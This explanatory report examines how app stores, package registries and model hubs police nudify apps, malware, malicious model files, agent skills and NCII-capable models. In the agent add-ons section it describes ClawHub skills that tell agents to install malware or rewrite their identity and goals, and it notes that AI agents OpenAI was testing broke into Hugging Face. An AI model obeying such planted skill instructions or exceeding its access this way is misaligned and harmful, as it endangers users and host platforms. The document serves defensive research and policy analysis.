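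The missing figure also makes trends hard to interpret. Google blocked 2.36 million apps in 2024, about a third more than in 2025, according to heise online's *Google* article on the 2025 results. Google credits its preventive measures with discouraging bad developers from trying. That may be right, but the number of blocked apps would also fall if reviewers had started to miss more bad ones.

### The rules on AI-generated content

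Google's policy for AI apps, *AI-Generated Content*, now requires developers to prevent their apps from generating prohibited material and to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Google (2024) was already telling developers in June 2024 that it would reject or remove apps that broke the policy.

Google's examples of violations include sexual deepfakes made without consent, recordings of real people that help scammers, deceptive election material and malicious code. The policy does not cover apps that merely host AI-generated content, apps whose only AI feature is summarizing, or productivity apps that use AI to improve an existing feature, such as drafting emails. Covered apps are judged by what they can generate, so an app that can produce prohibited content breaks the policy even if its store description is harmless.

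Apple has no equivalent policy and relies on more general rules. Its guidelines ban "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and content that is "just plain creepy". Apps with user-generated content must have ways to filter and report objectionable material and to block abusive users. Apple may remove an app without notice if people end up using it mainly for pornography or to objectify real people. One privacy rule does mention AI, requiring apps to get the user's permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI.

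In June 2026 Apple tightened its rule on user-generated content. Under the new text, quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026), Apple will ask a developer to delete violating content and submit a plan to improve. Depending on the response, Apple may remove the app until it improves. Apple has threatened to remove the chatbot Grok under this rule, so the rule evidently covers at least some AI output. But the new text applies to content Apple has already found, and doesn't require a developer to show before the app is listed that its model will refuse to produce such content.

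### Why AI apps are hard to review

The imaginary face-swap app's model probably runs on a server owned by the developer or another company. In that case, the phone sends a photograph and displays whatever comes back, so the program that Apple scans contains no model. A reviewer can test the app while the server is running, but the developer could replace the model or loosen its filter the next day without submitting an update. Apple forbids apps to download code that changes their features, but the server would be sending different pictures, not code.

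Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, measured how common this arrangement is and how poorly app review handles it. They searched both stores for "face swap", collected 420 apps and excluded 265, mostly because the app lacked the right kind of face swap, was no longer in the store or didn't work. In each of the other 155, they tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using AI-generated pictures and paying for access when necessary. Among the 98 apps whose privacy policies discussed face data, 81 processed it on remote servers and 17 on the phone.

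The researchers tested every app with four pairs of pictures: a man and a woman with light skin, and a man and a woman with dark skin. In 109 apps, or 70 per cent, all four swaps worked. Thirty apps refused all four, and sixteen refused only some. A reviewer who had tried only the light-skinned woman would have seen a refusal from twelve of those sixteen and might have concluded that the filter worked. Reface, the most popular app in the sample, failed only with the dark-skinned man. Chatbots and image generators that accept typed requests are even harder to review, because a reviewer can't try every possible wording.

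The store pages didn't show which apps were unsafe. None of the descriptions mentioned undressing anyone, and apps whose terms of service banned explicit or abusive content were no more likely to block it. Popularity didn't predict safety either. A store therefore can't find these apps by reading their descriptions and terms, which is the cheapest kind of review. Daffalla and colleagues recommend that stores periodically test a sample of AI image apps by trying to misuse them.

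Of the sampled apps, 80 per cent on the App Store and 59 per cent on Google Play were unsafe, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that Google's AI policy may explain it. But the two samples contained different apps from different developers, which may account for some of the difference. Even if the policy explains all of it, more than half of the Android apps still allowed what Google tells developers to prevent.

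### Two audits of undressing apps

The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, searched for nudify apps, which use AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear undressed. Both stores prohibit these apps, and Google bans even those that "claim to undress people" as a prank.

The Tech Transparency Project published *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* in January 2026. Its testers searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and tried dozens of the top results, along with dozens of apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had given them. They used pictures of AI-generated women. If an app made images or videos, they uploaded a picture of a clothed woman and asked the app to undress her. If it swapped faces, they supplied a picture of a nude body. They used only free features, and where an app had none, they looked at the templates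 it advertised on its home screen.

They found 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 on the App Store as of 21 January. Thirty-eight were in both stores, leaving 64 different apps. The group later described the result as more than 100 apps, which counts those 38 twice. According to AppMagic, a company that estimates app sales, the apps had about 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue over their lifetimes. Apple and Google take up to 30 per cent of in-app purchases.

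One app, AI Dress Up, did detect the nudity. It blurred the picture and showed an adult-content warning, but revealed the picture when the tester tapped it. Google Play listed the app as suitable for all ages. The developer admitted that the app should not behave that way and released a stricter Android version, but said the iPhone version would take longer.

Apple and Google both asked the Tech Transparency Project for its list and declined to comment to it, but they responded to CNBC. Apple said it had removed 28 apps and warned other developers that they risked removal. The group counted 27 removals. Neither side has explained the difference, and outsiders can see only whether an app is still listed. Google said it had suspended several apps, and within hours it had removed 31.

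The Tech Transparency Project's second audit, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published in April, examined how people find these apps. The group set up new accounts on an iPhone and an Android phone and searched for seven terms: "nudify", "undress", "deepfake", "deepnude", "adult AI", "face swap" and "AI NSFW" (not safe for work). For each term, it recorded the store's autocomplete suggestions after every keystroke, then tried the first ten results, including advertisements.

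The searches produced 46 different apps on the App Store, of which 18 could undress women, and 49 on Google Play, of which 20 could. In three of the seven Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement for such an app. Apple sells and places all the advertising in its store, so it took money to promote apps that its own rules prohibit. Google displayed a row of sponsored apps in two searches, and one of those apps offered a template for removing the clothes of "a real person". Apple's autocomplete suggestions led to nine more nudify apps, and Google's led to two more.

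Thirty-one of the apps had age ratings that made them available to minors. Google spokesperson Dan Jackson said the International Age Rating Coalition sets the ratings on Google Play. But the ratings rely on information from developers, and a developer who doesn't know or won't admit what an app can do will supply wrong answers.

Some developers may not have known what their apps could produce. One iPhone app sent its image requests to Grok, and its developer told the group he had "no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". He tightened the moderation settings and raised the age rating from 16 to 18. A developer who controls such settings could loosen them just as easily after a review.

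After the April audit, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven. Apple declined to comment to the group. Jackson said that Google had suspended many of the apps, was still working through the list, and investigates violations when people report them. Investigating reports is a reasonable way to handle complaints, but pre-listing review is supposed to find violations before anyone complains.

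The January audit had some lasting effect. When the testers returned to DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart, which had all produced nudity in January, the apps no longer did, though they would still put a woman in a bikini. The group considers this a breach of Google's rule against degrading or objectifying people. Reface's legal counsel disagreed about that app's bikini templates and said that Google had investigated the app after the January audit and found it fully compliant. Whether such images break the rule depends on how Google interprets it, and a count of violating apps that includes swimwear will be higher than one limited to nudity.

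AppMagic put the April apps at 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue. The drop from 705 million doesn't mean that people were downloading fewer of these apps, because both figures are lifetime totals and the two audits covered different but overlapping sets of apps. DreamFace, for instance, had more than 10 million downloads by January, and those would still count in April. A single very popular app, such as Reface with more than 100 million installations on Google Play, can also shift the total. The totals also don't measure how often people used the apps to undress somebody, since many people install a face-swap app to make jokes.

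The audits have other limits. The testers chose search terms likely to turn up violations, so the April result of about 40 per cent applies to those searches, not to the stores as a whole. They also tried only free features, so they probably missed some apps that undress people in photos for a fee. Daffalla and colleagues did pay, and found that about half of the face-swap apps they tested required a purchase. But they used only one search term, so they missed apps that use other names for the same feature. None of these studies can therefore establish the miss rate, which the companies' own statistics omit, though they show that reviewers approved dozens of apps whose violations an outsider could quickly find with a made-up photograph.

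### Identity checks outside the store

Stores have less control over apps that people install from elsewhere. Apple allows rival iPhone marketplaces in the European Union and Japan, and it checks their apps against only some of its guidelines, such as those on truthful developer identity, hidden features and downloaded code. It does not apply its bans on pornography and on apps used to objectify people, so a nudify app that Apple would reject from its own store might still pass.

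Google also scans apps from outside Google Play. Its scanner, Play Protect, is built into Android and identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from these sources in 2025. But a scammer who loses one app can make another under a different name. In August 2025 Google (2025) announced that it would require developers to verify their identity and register their apps, even if they never use its store.

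The requirement took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that it applied only to apps from participating stores on certified devices, meaning those Google has approved. The original plan would have covered any app on a certified device in those countries from the start.

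The worldwide rollout of Android developer verification begins in January 2027. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists the seven stores that go first: Google Play and those of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Transsion and Vivo. Over the following months, Google will extend the check to every other source, including websites. Developers have already registered millions of apps, which Google says account for more than 99 per cent of Android installations.

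Google has made two exceptions. Students and hobbyists can get a limited account without paying a fee or showing government identification, and share their apps with up to 50 devices. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps by completing a series of extra steps that Google calls an advanced flow. Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, notes that these steps include a 24-hour wait. The wait makes it much harder for a scammer to talk someone through an installation over the phone, and delays a user who wants the app by only a day.

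Opponents still see the change as the end of Android's openness. Keep Android Open's campaign page, *Your phone is about to stop being yours*, says Google will block every unregistered app "with no opt-out", although the advanced flow contradicts this. The campaign's point about who decides is stronger, because developers will need Google's approval to make an app easy for ordinary users to install, even if they distribute it outside Google's store.

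Verification also checks only who made an app. Google already verifies developers on Google Play, and the auditors still found 55 nudify apps there. A verified name helps keep a banned developer from coming back, but it is less useful to a victim who wants to sue. Only three of the 70 Android face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested came from developers with a US address.

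## Removing malicious code from package registries and model files

Package registries ban malware, meaning code written to harm whoever runs it. This rule is easier to apply than most app store rules, because a package that steals passwords breaks it whatever its description says. But registries traditionally published every upload immediately and looked for problems afterwards, so malware usually reached some users before anyone caught it.

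The main reason is volume. GitHub counts more than 30,000 new packages on npm each day, more than the number of submissions Apple's App Store receives. PyPI (2025) reported 3.9 million new files for the year, or more than 10,000 a day. PyPI belongs to a non-profit, the Python Software Foundation, and at the end of 2024 it had one full-time security employee. Programmers also expect new versions to be available immediately, especially if they fix a security flaw.

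Automatic blocking would be faster than human review, but malware is so rare that even an accurate scanner raises many false alarms. GitHub pointed out in April 2026 that wrongly flagging 1 per cent of uploads would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector tuned to flag only about one harmless package in a thousand. Over 37 days it checked 91,949 PyPI packages and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, with two false alarms a day, which is few enough for a person to check easily. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would have raised about 25 false alarms a day.

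### One package from upload to warning

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use AI models from many companies through one interface. In early 2026 attackers used its publishing token to release versions that collected passwords and other credentials from any computer that installed them. The token, a kind of password that lets automated tools publish new versions, had leaked through a compromised security tool.

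According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package 1 hour and 12 minutes after that. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. Thirteen users reported the package through a feature that PyPI had added in 2024.

PyPI's figures also show why the number was so high. Users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 260,000 times in two and a half hours. So between 40 and 50 per cent of installations must have fetched whatever version was newest. The rest were safe because programmers had pinned the package, telling their tools to keep using a particular older version.

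PyPI blocked LiteLLM by putting it in quarantine. Until 2024, its administrators' main tool was to delete a project, which was disruptive and practically irreversible. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that a quarantined project disappears from the index that installation tools use, and its owner cannot change it, but an administrator can easily restore it. Administrators can therefore act on a credible report from a phone at a weekend and investigate later. They quarantined about 140 projects in the first few months and restored only one, whose owner had broken a rule against deliberately obscured code and then corrected the violation.

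PyPI designed quarantine to cover a whole project, including safe older versions. It accepted this in 2024 because malware usually came in new projects that contained nothing else, and it considered hijackings of established projects rare. Such hijackings have since become much more common.

PyPI's staff then worked with LiteLLM's maintainers to replace the stolen token and remove the malicious versions. This protected new users but not computers that had already installed the package, and the attackers still had the credentials they had stolen. Because people can install packages without an account, PyPI couldn't simply email the victims, so it published an advisory. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, describes how a scanning tool can compare a program's components with a shared database of malicious packages, which now includes LiteLLM. GitHub's Dependabot sends similar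 alerts. These warnings reach only people who use such tools, and those people still have to replace every password the malware could have read.

The same attackers' code turned up in a second package, telnyx, and this time PyPI's software quarantined it without waiting for an administrator. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from researchers it trusts, and enough of these reports trigger an automatic quarantine. The malicious versions were still available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, over an hour longer than LiteLLM's. Automatic quarantine depends on people noticing the malware and reporting it.

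### How long malware stays available

PyPI handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. It dealt with 66 per cent of them within four hours and 92 per cent within a day, and the slowest took four days. In *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, Larson (2026) gives a newer count of more than 2,800 reports since the previous year's conference. These are good results for such a small staff, but PyPI measures response times from when somebody reports a package, which excludes the time before anyone noticed it.

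Malicious code in popular packages usually stays online only briefly. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed twelve attacks on npm and PyPI that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Obscure malicious packages can stay online for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages from a campaign that began in August 2023. Any average time to removal leaves out malicious packages that nobody has found yet.

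Counts of npm malware vary even more. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports that the security company ReversingLabs found more than 10,000 malicious open-source packages in 2025, 90 per cent of them on npm, while its count for PyPI fell from 1,575 to 891. The npm figure is about 25 packages a day, whereas GitHub cites hundreds. Part of the difference must come from how malware is defined, because a single campaign in 2025 put more than 150,000 packages on npm within a few days, fifteen times ReversingLabs' total for the year. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* calls all of those packages malicious.

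Removing malicious code from its original source doesn't always remove the copies that a registry's own tools use. Programmers using the Go language often download code through a proxy, a server that keeps copies of packages from GitHub and other sites. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) followed one malicious campaign and found at least 1,577 items that had entered the proxy before their sources disappeared from GitHub. Many remained available there long afterwards.

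### left-pad and the cost of a removal

Fast removal can also be dangerous, as npm learned in March 2016. The programmer Azer Koçulu had published a package called kik, and the messaging company Kik wanted the name. When npm sided with the company, Koçulu withdrew all his packages, more than 250 of them. One was left-pad, eleven lines of code that add spaces or other characters to the start of a text until it reaches a chosen length.

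Very few programmers had chosen to use left-pad, but several popular tools depended on packages that depended on it, so programmers around the world couldn't build their software. Another developer published a replacement within minutes, but many programs required the exact old version, so npm restored that version from a backup about two and a half hours after the trouble began. npm then required authors to go through its staff to withdraw any package more than 24 hours old, and the staff would first check whether other packages needed it.

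Left-pad was not malicious, and its own author had removed it, but a registry that wrongly deleted a package as malware would do the same damage. A mistaken removal from an app store harms one developer and that app's users, whereas one from a registry can break thousands of programs whose developers have never heard of the package. This is a strong argument for quarantining packages rather than deleting them, and for blocking single versions where possible.

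### Shai-Hulud and the new publishing rules

In September 2025 attackers released Shai-Hulud, a worm, or malware that spreads by itself. It stole publishing credentials from programmers who installed an infected package, then used those credentials to infect the programmers' own packages. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that the company removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked uploads that contained known signs of the worm. A second wave followed in November. ReversingLabs counted more than 1,000 infected packages across the two waves and estimated that the wider campaign exposed 25,000 GitHub repositories. Attackers did not exploit PyPI, but PyPI found some of its users' tokens among the exposed material and cancelled them as a precaution.

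A registry that deletes infected packages one by one will struggle to keep up with a worm, so most of the changes that followed make stolen credentials less useful. Both npm and PyPI encourage trusted publishing, in which the service that builds a package proves its identity to the registry and receives a short-lived credential, so there is no long-lasting token to steal. More than 50,000 PyPI projects were using this method by the end of 2025.

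GitHub made several other changes to npm in 2026. Since May, maintainers have been able to require a second login check before an automated upload goes public. Since June, npm has locked important accounts for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to react. Version 12 of npm's installation tool runs a package's installation scripts only if the user approves them. PyPI now rejects new files for any version more than 14 days old, so an attacker cannot add malware to an older version that people already trust.

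Attackers can still take over the system that builds a package. Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishing arrangements.

Users can also protect themselves with a cooldown, a setting that makes an installation tool ignore any version younger than a chosen age. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction, a strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious versions, and a seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40. This works because researchers and automated scanners examine new packages during the wait. Cooldowns also delay fixes, so Dependabot, which has waited three days by default since July 2026, exempts security updates.

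A more sophisticated rule, available as an optional setting in the installation tool pnpm, did worse. It rejects any version with weaker proof of origin than an earlier version of the same package. It would have flagged 17 of the 41 malicious versions, but Santos-Grueiro concludes that the attackers could have got 15 of those past it with the access they had. The rule also stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages from installing. Fourteen of these failures occurred because it blocked a legitimate security fix that a maintainer had published by hand in 2023. The fix was to semver, a small package that programmers download about a billion times a week, and blocking it broke many other packages, as happened with left-pad.

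### npm starts checking first

On 28 July 2026 npm began automatically scanning packages for malware before publishing them, instead of afterwards. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) says the scan usually takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Publishers can appeal. GitHub tolerates dual-use code, such as legitimate security tools that look like malware, but publishers must declare these tools and explain their purpose.

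OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, welcomed the change but said the announcement lacked evidence. GitHub gave no catch rate, false-alarm rate or time limit for appeals. The site also argues that npm cannot combine a five-minute decision with the human review it described in April. That criticism goes a little too far, since npm can release harmless packages within minutes and hold doubtful ones for longer. The site's stronger objection is that five minutes is enough to recognise known malware, but probably not to catch a package that stays harmless until its third update.

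The early results are mixed at best. A week after the announcement, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported another large outbreak, though GitHub had not said when the scanning would begin. A smaller failure in September is more telling because the scan missed a file that security companies had already described in detail. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the security company Aikido had found four new npm releases carrying a version of Shai-Hulud identical to one from May.

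### Model files that run code

Some model files contain not only the model's numbers but also instructions that a computer runs when it opens the file. The best-known format that allows this is pickle, which comes with Python. A pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding a saved object. A step can load a function from elsewhere on the computer and run it, and the format does not limit this to harmless functions. Opening a malicious pickle file can therefore run code that steals the user's passwords before they have used the model.

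Newer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF avoid the problem by storing only data in a fixed layout, so a program reads the numbers into memory and has no instructions to follow. Pickle is still used because it can save complicated models that a table of numbers can't fully describe. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3 per cent of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Users can open pickle files with a restricted loader that permits only approved functions, but one such loader, PickleBall, failed to open 20 per cent of the harmless models in a test.

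Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows users the results. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that the label on a file is the most severe one any scanner gave it. This helps when one scanner catches what the others miss, but it also means one scanner's mistake is enough to mark a harmless file as unsafe. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand all 21 pickle files labelled "unsafe" in their sample and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a common Python function for an ordinary purpose.

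*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a system that opens each model in an isolated process, runs it on made-up input and records the system calls it makes. Ali and Case tested 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in the spring of 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. They describe two of these as real-world malware. One, which gave an outsider control of the user's computer, had been on the site for three days and had 108 downloads.

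The table combines both studies. The first column of figures shows how many of the 41 malicious models each scanner detected, and the second shows how many harmless files it wrongly flagged.

| Scanner | Malicious models detected (Ali and Case) | Harmless files wrongly flagged (Qin and colleagues) | Files it managed to scan (Qin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 4.2% | 69.8% |
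| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | 56% | 25.4% | 97.5% |
| Fickling | 80% | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| ModelAudit | 93% | Not tested | Not tested |

Fickling's 80 per cent detection rate is less impressive than it looks because the scanner flags nearly everything. The detection rates may also be too high for all four scanners, because ModelShield found the 41 models and would have missed any malware that stayed inactive during its test.

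Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, traces the steps in a pickle file without running them and uses a language model to check whether they make sense for loading a model. It caught all 92 malicious files in its developers' benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones. Suppose a hub scans 100,000 pickle files and 40 are malicious, which is close to the rate that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face. At its benchmark rates, DITTO would catch all 40 but also raise about 700 false alarms, so only about one alert in 19 would point to a malicious file. PickleScan's error rate would produce about 25,000 false alarms.

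Running every model is slower but feasible. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model. At that rate, a hundred machines could get through three million models in under five days, though the total would be somewhat higher because some models take much longer. A hub could also stop accepting pickle files wherever a safer format works, leaving far fewer files to scan.

Scanning uploads protects users only if the hub itself is secure, because an intruder with enough access could in principle alter models that users already trust. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

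### Add-ons for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as answering email or editing files. Users extend agents with connectors, which link them to other services, and with skills, which are folders of written instructions that sometimes include code. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, has its own skill registry, ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone could publish there with a text file and a week-old GitHub account.

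Criminals took advantage almost immediately. The security company Koi Security audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and reported in February that 341 of them, about 12 per cent, were malicious. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a later scan found more than 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) gives a total of at least 1,184, all from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings to rank their skills above legitimate ones. *Technical Report* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 76, but its researchers counted only skills they had confirmed by hand and did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged. Some of the 76 were still available when they wrote.

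Most of these skills delivered ordinary malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 of them and finds that 86.3 per cent offered a harmless-looking task but told the user or the agent to install something else first. A scanner can often detect the extra program or the link to it. A few skills instead rewrote the agent's description of its own identity and goals.

Such skills are hard to scan for because the harmful part may be plain English. An instruction to copy a folder to a remote server might be meant to back up files or to steal them. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) concludes that a reviewer has to consider a skill's purpose, what it tells the user and where it sends data, as well as any code it contains. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that, by ClawHub's own account, the registry had added automated security reviews, file scanning and a block on downloads of malicious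 releases by May. ClawHub was also considering whether to reserve names that an agent might confuse with those of real skills.

### Why malware is the easy case

Despite these failures, malware is the kind of harm that distribution platforms are best placed to stop, because people broadly agree on what it is and suspicious files can be tested. Almost nobody defends a package that secretly steals passwords, and the disputed cases, mostly security research, are few enough for a person to review. An analyst who runs a file in isolation and sees it send passwords to a stranger has direct proof, and the platform can then remove every identical copy without another investigation.

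The most important advantage platforms have in removing malicious code is that the victims are their own users. These users report malware, as 13 of them did with LiteLLM, and they accept delays and extra login checks because these protect them. They also delete malicious code once they learn they have installed it. Platforms have commercial reasons to remove it too.

Many of these methods fail when a model works as its maker intended. Hugging Face hosts model variants that no longer refuse requests. If one is saved in Safetensors format, every malware scanner should pass it, because the file contains no code and does nothing to the computer that opens it. An analyst can run the model, but its answers may not distinguish it from legitimate models, and people disagree about whether it is harmful at all.

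The person who downloads the model has no complaint about it. If the model later helps someone harass a stranger or break into a company, the victim has probably never visited the hub and is unlikely to report anything to it. A LiteLLM user who was warned about the package would delete it, but a similar warning might only prompt the model's user to make a backup.

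## Finding prohibited capabilities among millions of hosted models

People who download a prohibited model rarely complain about it, so a hub that wants to enforce its rules has to search for prohibited models itself. A moderator who spent five minutes on each of Hugging Face's roughly three million models would need over a century of working time. Hubs therefore need faster ways to search, most of which reveal only part of what a model can do.

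### Six ways to search

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User reports | Models that somebody has noticed and objects to | Harm that the victim can't trace to a model | Staff time for each report |
| Names and tags | Models whose uploaders advertise a banned use | Bland or coded names | Very low: a text search |
| Example images | What the uploader chose to show | Pages with harmless pictures or none | Low: one automated check per picture |
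| Source code | Whether a Space contains a filter | Whether the filter works, and what any outside service does | Low: a language model can read each program |
| Test inputs | What the model does when asked | Anything that needs a code word, a second model or an untried prompt | High: computing time for every model, plus staff to check doubtful results |
| Live monitoring | What users ask for and receive | Everything done with downloaded copies | High and continuous, with a loss of privacy for all users |

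Victims of fake nudes rarely know which model to report, and journalists have reported some models instead. In July 2025 Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models it had found for making deepfake pornography, and the company removed some of them. A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described many more that were still available, none of them behind an age check. Each report identifies one page, so unless the hub's staff look for similar pages, someone outside the company has to repeat the search.

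Searching names and tags takes so little computation that a hub could do it every day. The 6,500 models without safeguards that Stokel-Walker reported were easy to count because their uploaders had labelled them "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, also used metadata, the descriptive information attached to uploads, to find deepfake models on Hugging Face and Civitai. Many uploaders would presumably drop a label once a hub began deleting every model that carried it.

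A hub can sometimes recognize a file without knowing what it does. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July 2025 that users had moved thousands of models to Hugging Face after Civitai banned them. If Civitai shared the digital fingerprints of its banned files (short codes calculated from their contents), Hugging Face could automatically block exact copies. An uploader could get around the block by changing a single number in the file, but many wouldn't bother until the blocking started.

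Many model pages also include sample pictures. Software can detect nudity in them, but it can't determine whether the person is real or agreed to the picture. The uploader chooses the samples, so a page full of landscapes is little evidence that the model can't produce prohibited images.

Running the models gives much better evidence. If each test took one minute on a graphics processor that costs $2 an hour, testing three million models would take 50,000 hours and cost $100,000, which a company of Hugging Face's size could afford. The real cost would be higher, because large models take longer to load and an add-on works only with the right base model. A hub would also need different tests for different rules, since testing whether an image model will undress a woman in a photo doesn't show whether a language model will write ransomware.

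### AI Forensics' tests of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, the European non-profit AI Forensics used three of these methods to search Hugging Face for tools that make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). NCII means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) report the results in *Unmoderated by Design*. They take no position against pornography in general, and Hugging Face's own policy already prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent.

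They began with the source code of Spaces, Hugging Face's demonstration apps. On 25 June they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task. They then asked GLM-5.2, a large language model, to check the code of those that produced images or video for any moderation. It reviewed nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. Only about 15 (3 per cent) showed evidence of checking their output, and none checked what users typed or uploaded.

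Most of the Spaces that did check used a function supplied with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model. The function examines each finished picture and returns an error message instead if it finds explicit content. Adding it takes a few lines of code, so the low figure probably reflects developers' priorities more than technical difficulty.

A language model can misread code, and this review could find only the filters written into a Space's own code. Some Spaces send their requests to another company, which may have its own filter, and the underlying model may also refuse a request. Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore tested the models too.

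Researchers tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain six-word request to make the person topless without changing the face or pose. Seven of the top nine produced the requested image. The researchers tried no tricks or rewording, so the other two might also have produced it with a more carefully written request.

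Some press accounts describe this as a test of nine Spaces, whereas Bouchaud and Semenzin refer to the models behind them. A Space can block an image that its model would generate, but so few Spaces had filters that the distinction probably has little effect on the result. Nine models are too few to estimate a rate for the whole hub, though they are among those that visitors are most likely to find.

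### A week of real requests

An image-editing model that can undress people might still be used mostly for ordinary edits. To find out what people wanted, the researchers put their own image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face and recorded what visitors submitted. The Spaces never produced images and showed every visitor an ordinary error message. The page told visitors not to submit personal information or pictures they had no right to use.

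In one week the researchers collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. They classified them using Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model that can interpret text and pictures. The model labelled 73 per cent, or about 790, as sexual. Of these, 83 per cent were requests to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the uploaded picture, and 95 per cent of those people were women. Most of the non-sexual requests were for everyday editing, such as removing a background.

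Recognizable people accounted for only 3.6 per cent of requests. A hub that searched for celebrities' names would therefore miss most of this demand. Bouchaud and Semenzin say they don't know how many of the other pictures showed real people and how many were themselves AI-generated.

The published figures for children differ slightly. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that 6.7 per cent of the sexual requests targeted a minor, or about 53 requests, which is 4.9 per cent of all submissions. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), a technical note on the same experiment, gives "up to 4.5%" of cases. If that means all submissions, it is about 49 requests, and the different bases would explain most of the gap. Both figures also depend on software to judge age, which is especially difficult with older teenagers. The researchers checked some of the classifications by hand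 but published no error rate.

The 73 per cent figure also comes from self-selected visitors to new image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face, and the share elsewhere could be much lower. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests to undress people. Somebody who wants to undress a classmate therefore has reason to try one unfamiliar Space after another, whereas somebody who wants to remove a background can use almost any image editor.

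The number of people who sent the requests is also unknown, because the researchers protected privacy by not recording accounts or internet addresses. They removed duplicates, but a visitor who got an error message and reworded the request would have been counted twice. The 790 sexual requests could have come from hundreds of people or from a much smaller number who kept trying.

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73 per cent a lower bound because they never advertised their Spaces for sexual use. That is reasonable for Spaces that openly offer to undress people, but an established photo-restoration Space might well receive a smaller share. Hugging Face is much better placed to find out, since it runs most Spaces on its own machines and could sample their traffic without setting up decoys.

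Despite these uncertainties, the experiment is strong evidence that the problem is common. Even if a quarter of the requests the classifier labelled sexual were not, more than half of all submissions would still have been sexual.

### Hugging Face's reply

Hugging Face told WIRED that it had no technical means of checking every request and result on its site. It acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. Both statements appear in a letter that the Joint Economic Committee published. Senator Maggie Hassan, the committee's senior Democrat, sent the letter to Delangue on 30 July, two days after the study came out.

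Hassan asked how Hugging Face had reviewed Spaces before they became public, whether it had ever tried to filter prompts or outputs, and what had prevented it from doing so. She also asked how many Spaces it had identified as capable of making NCII, how many it had removed and how a victim could report one. She set a deadline of 20 August, but neither side appears to have published an answer, so outsiders can't tell how many Spaces Hugging Face removed.

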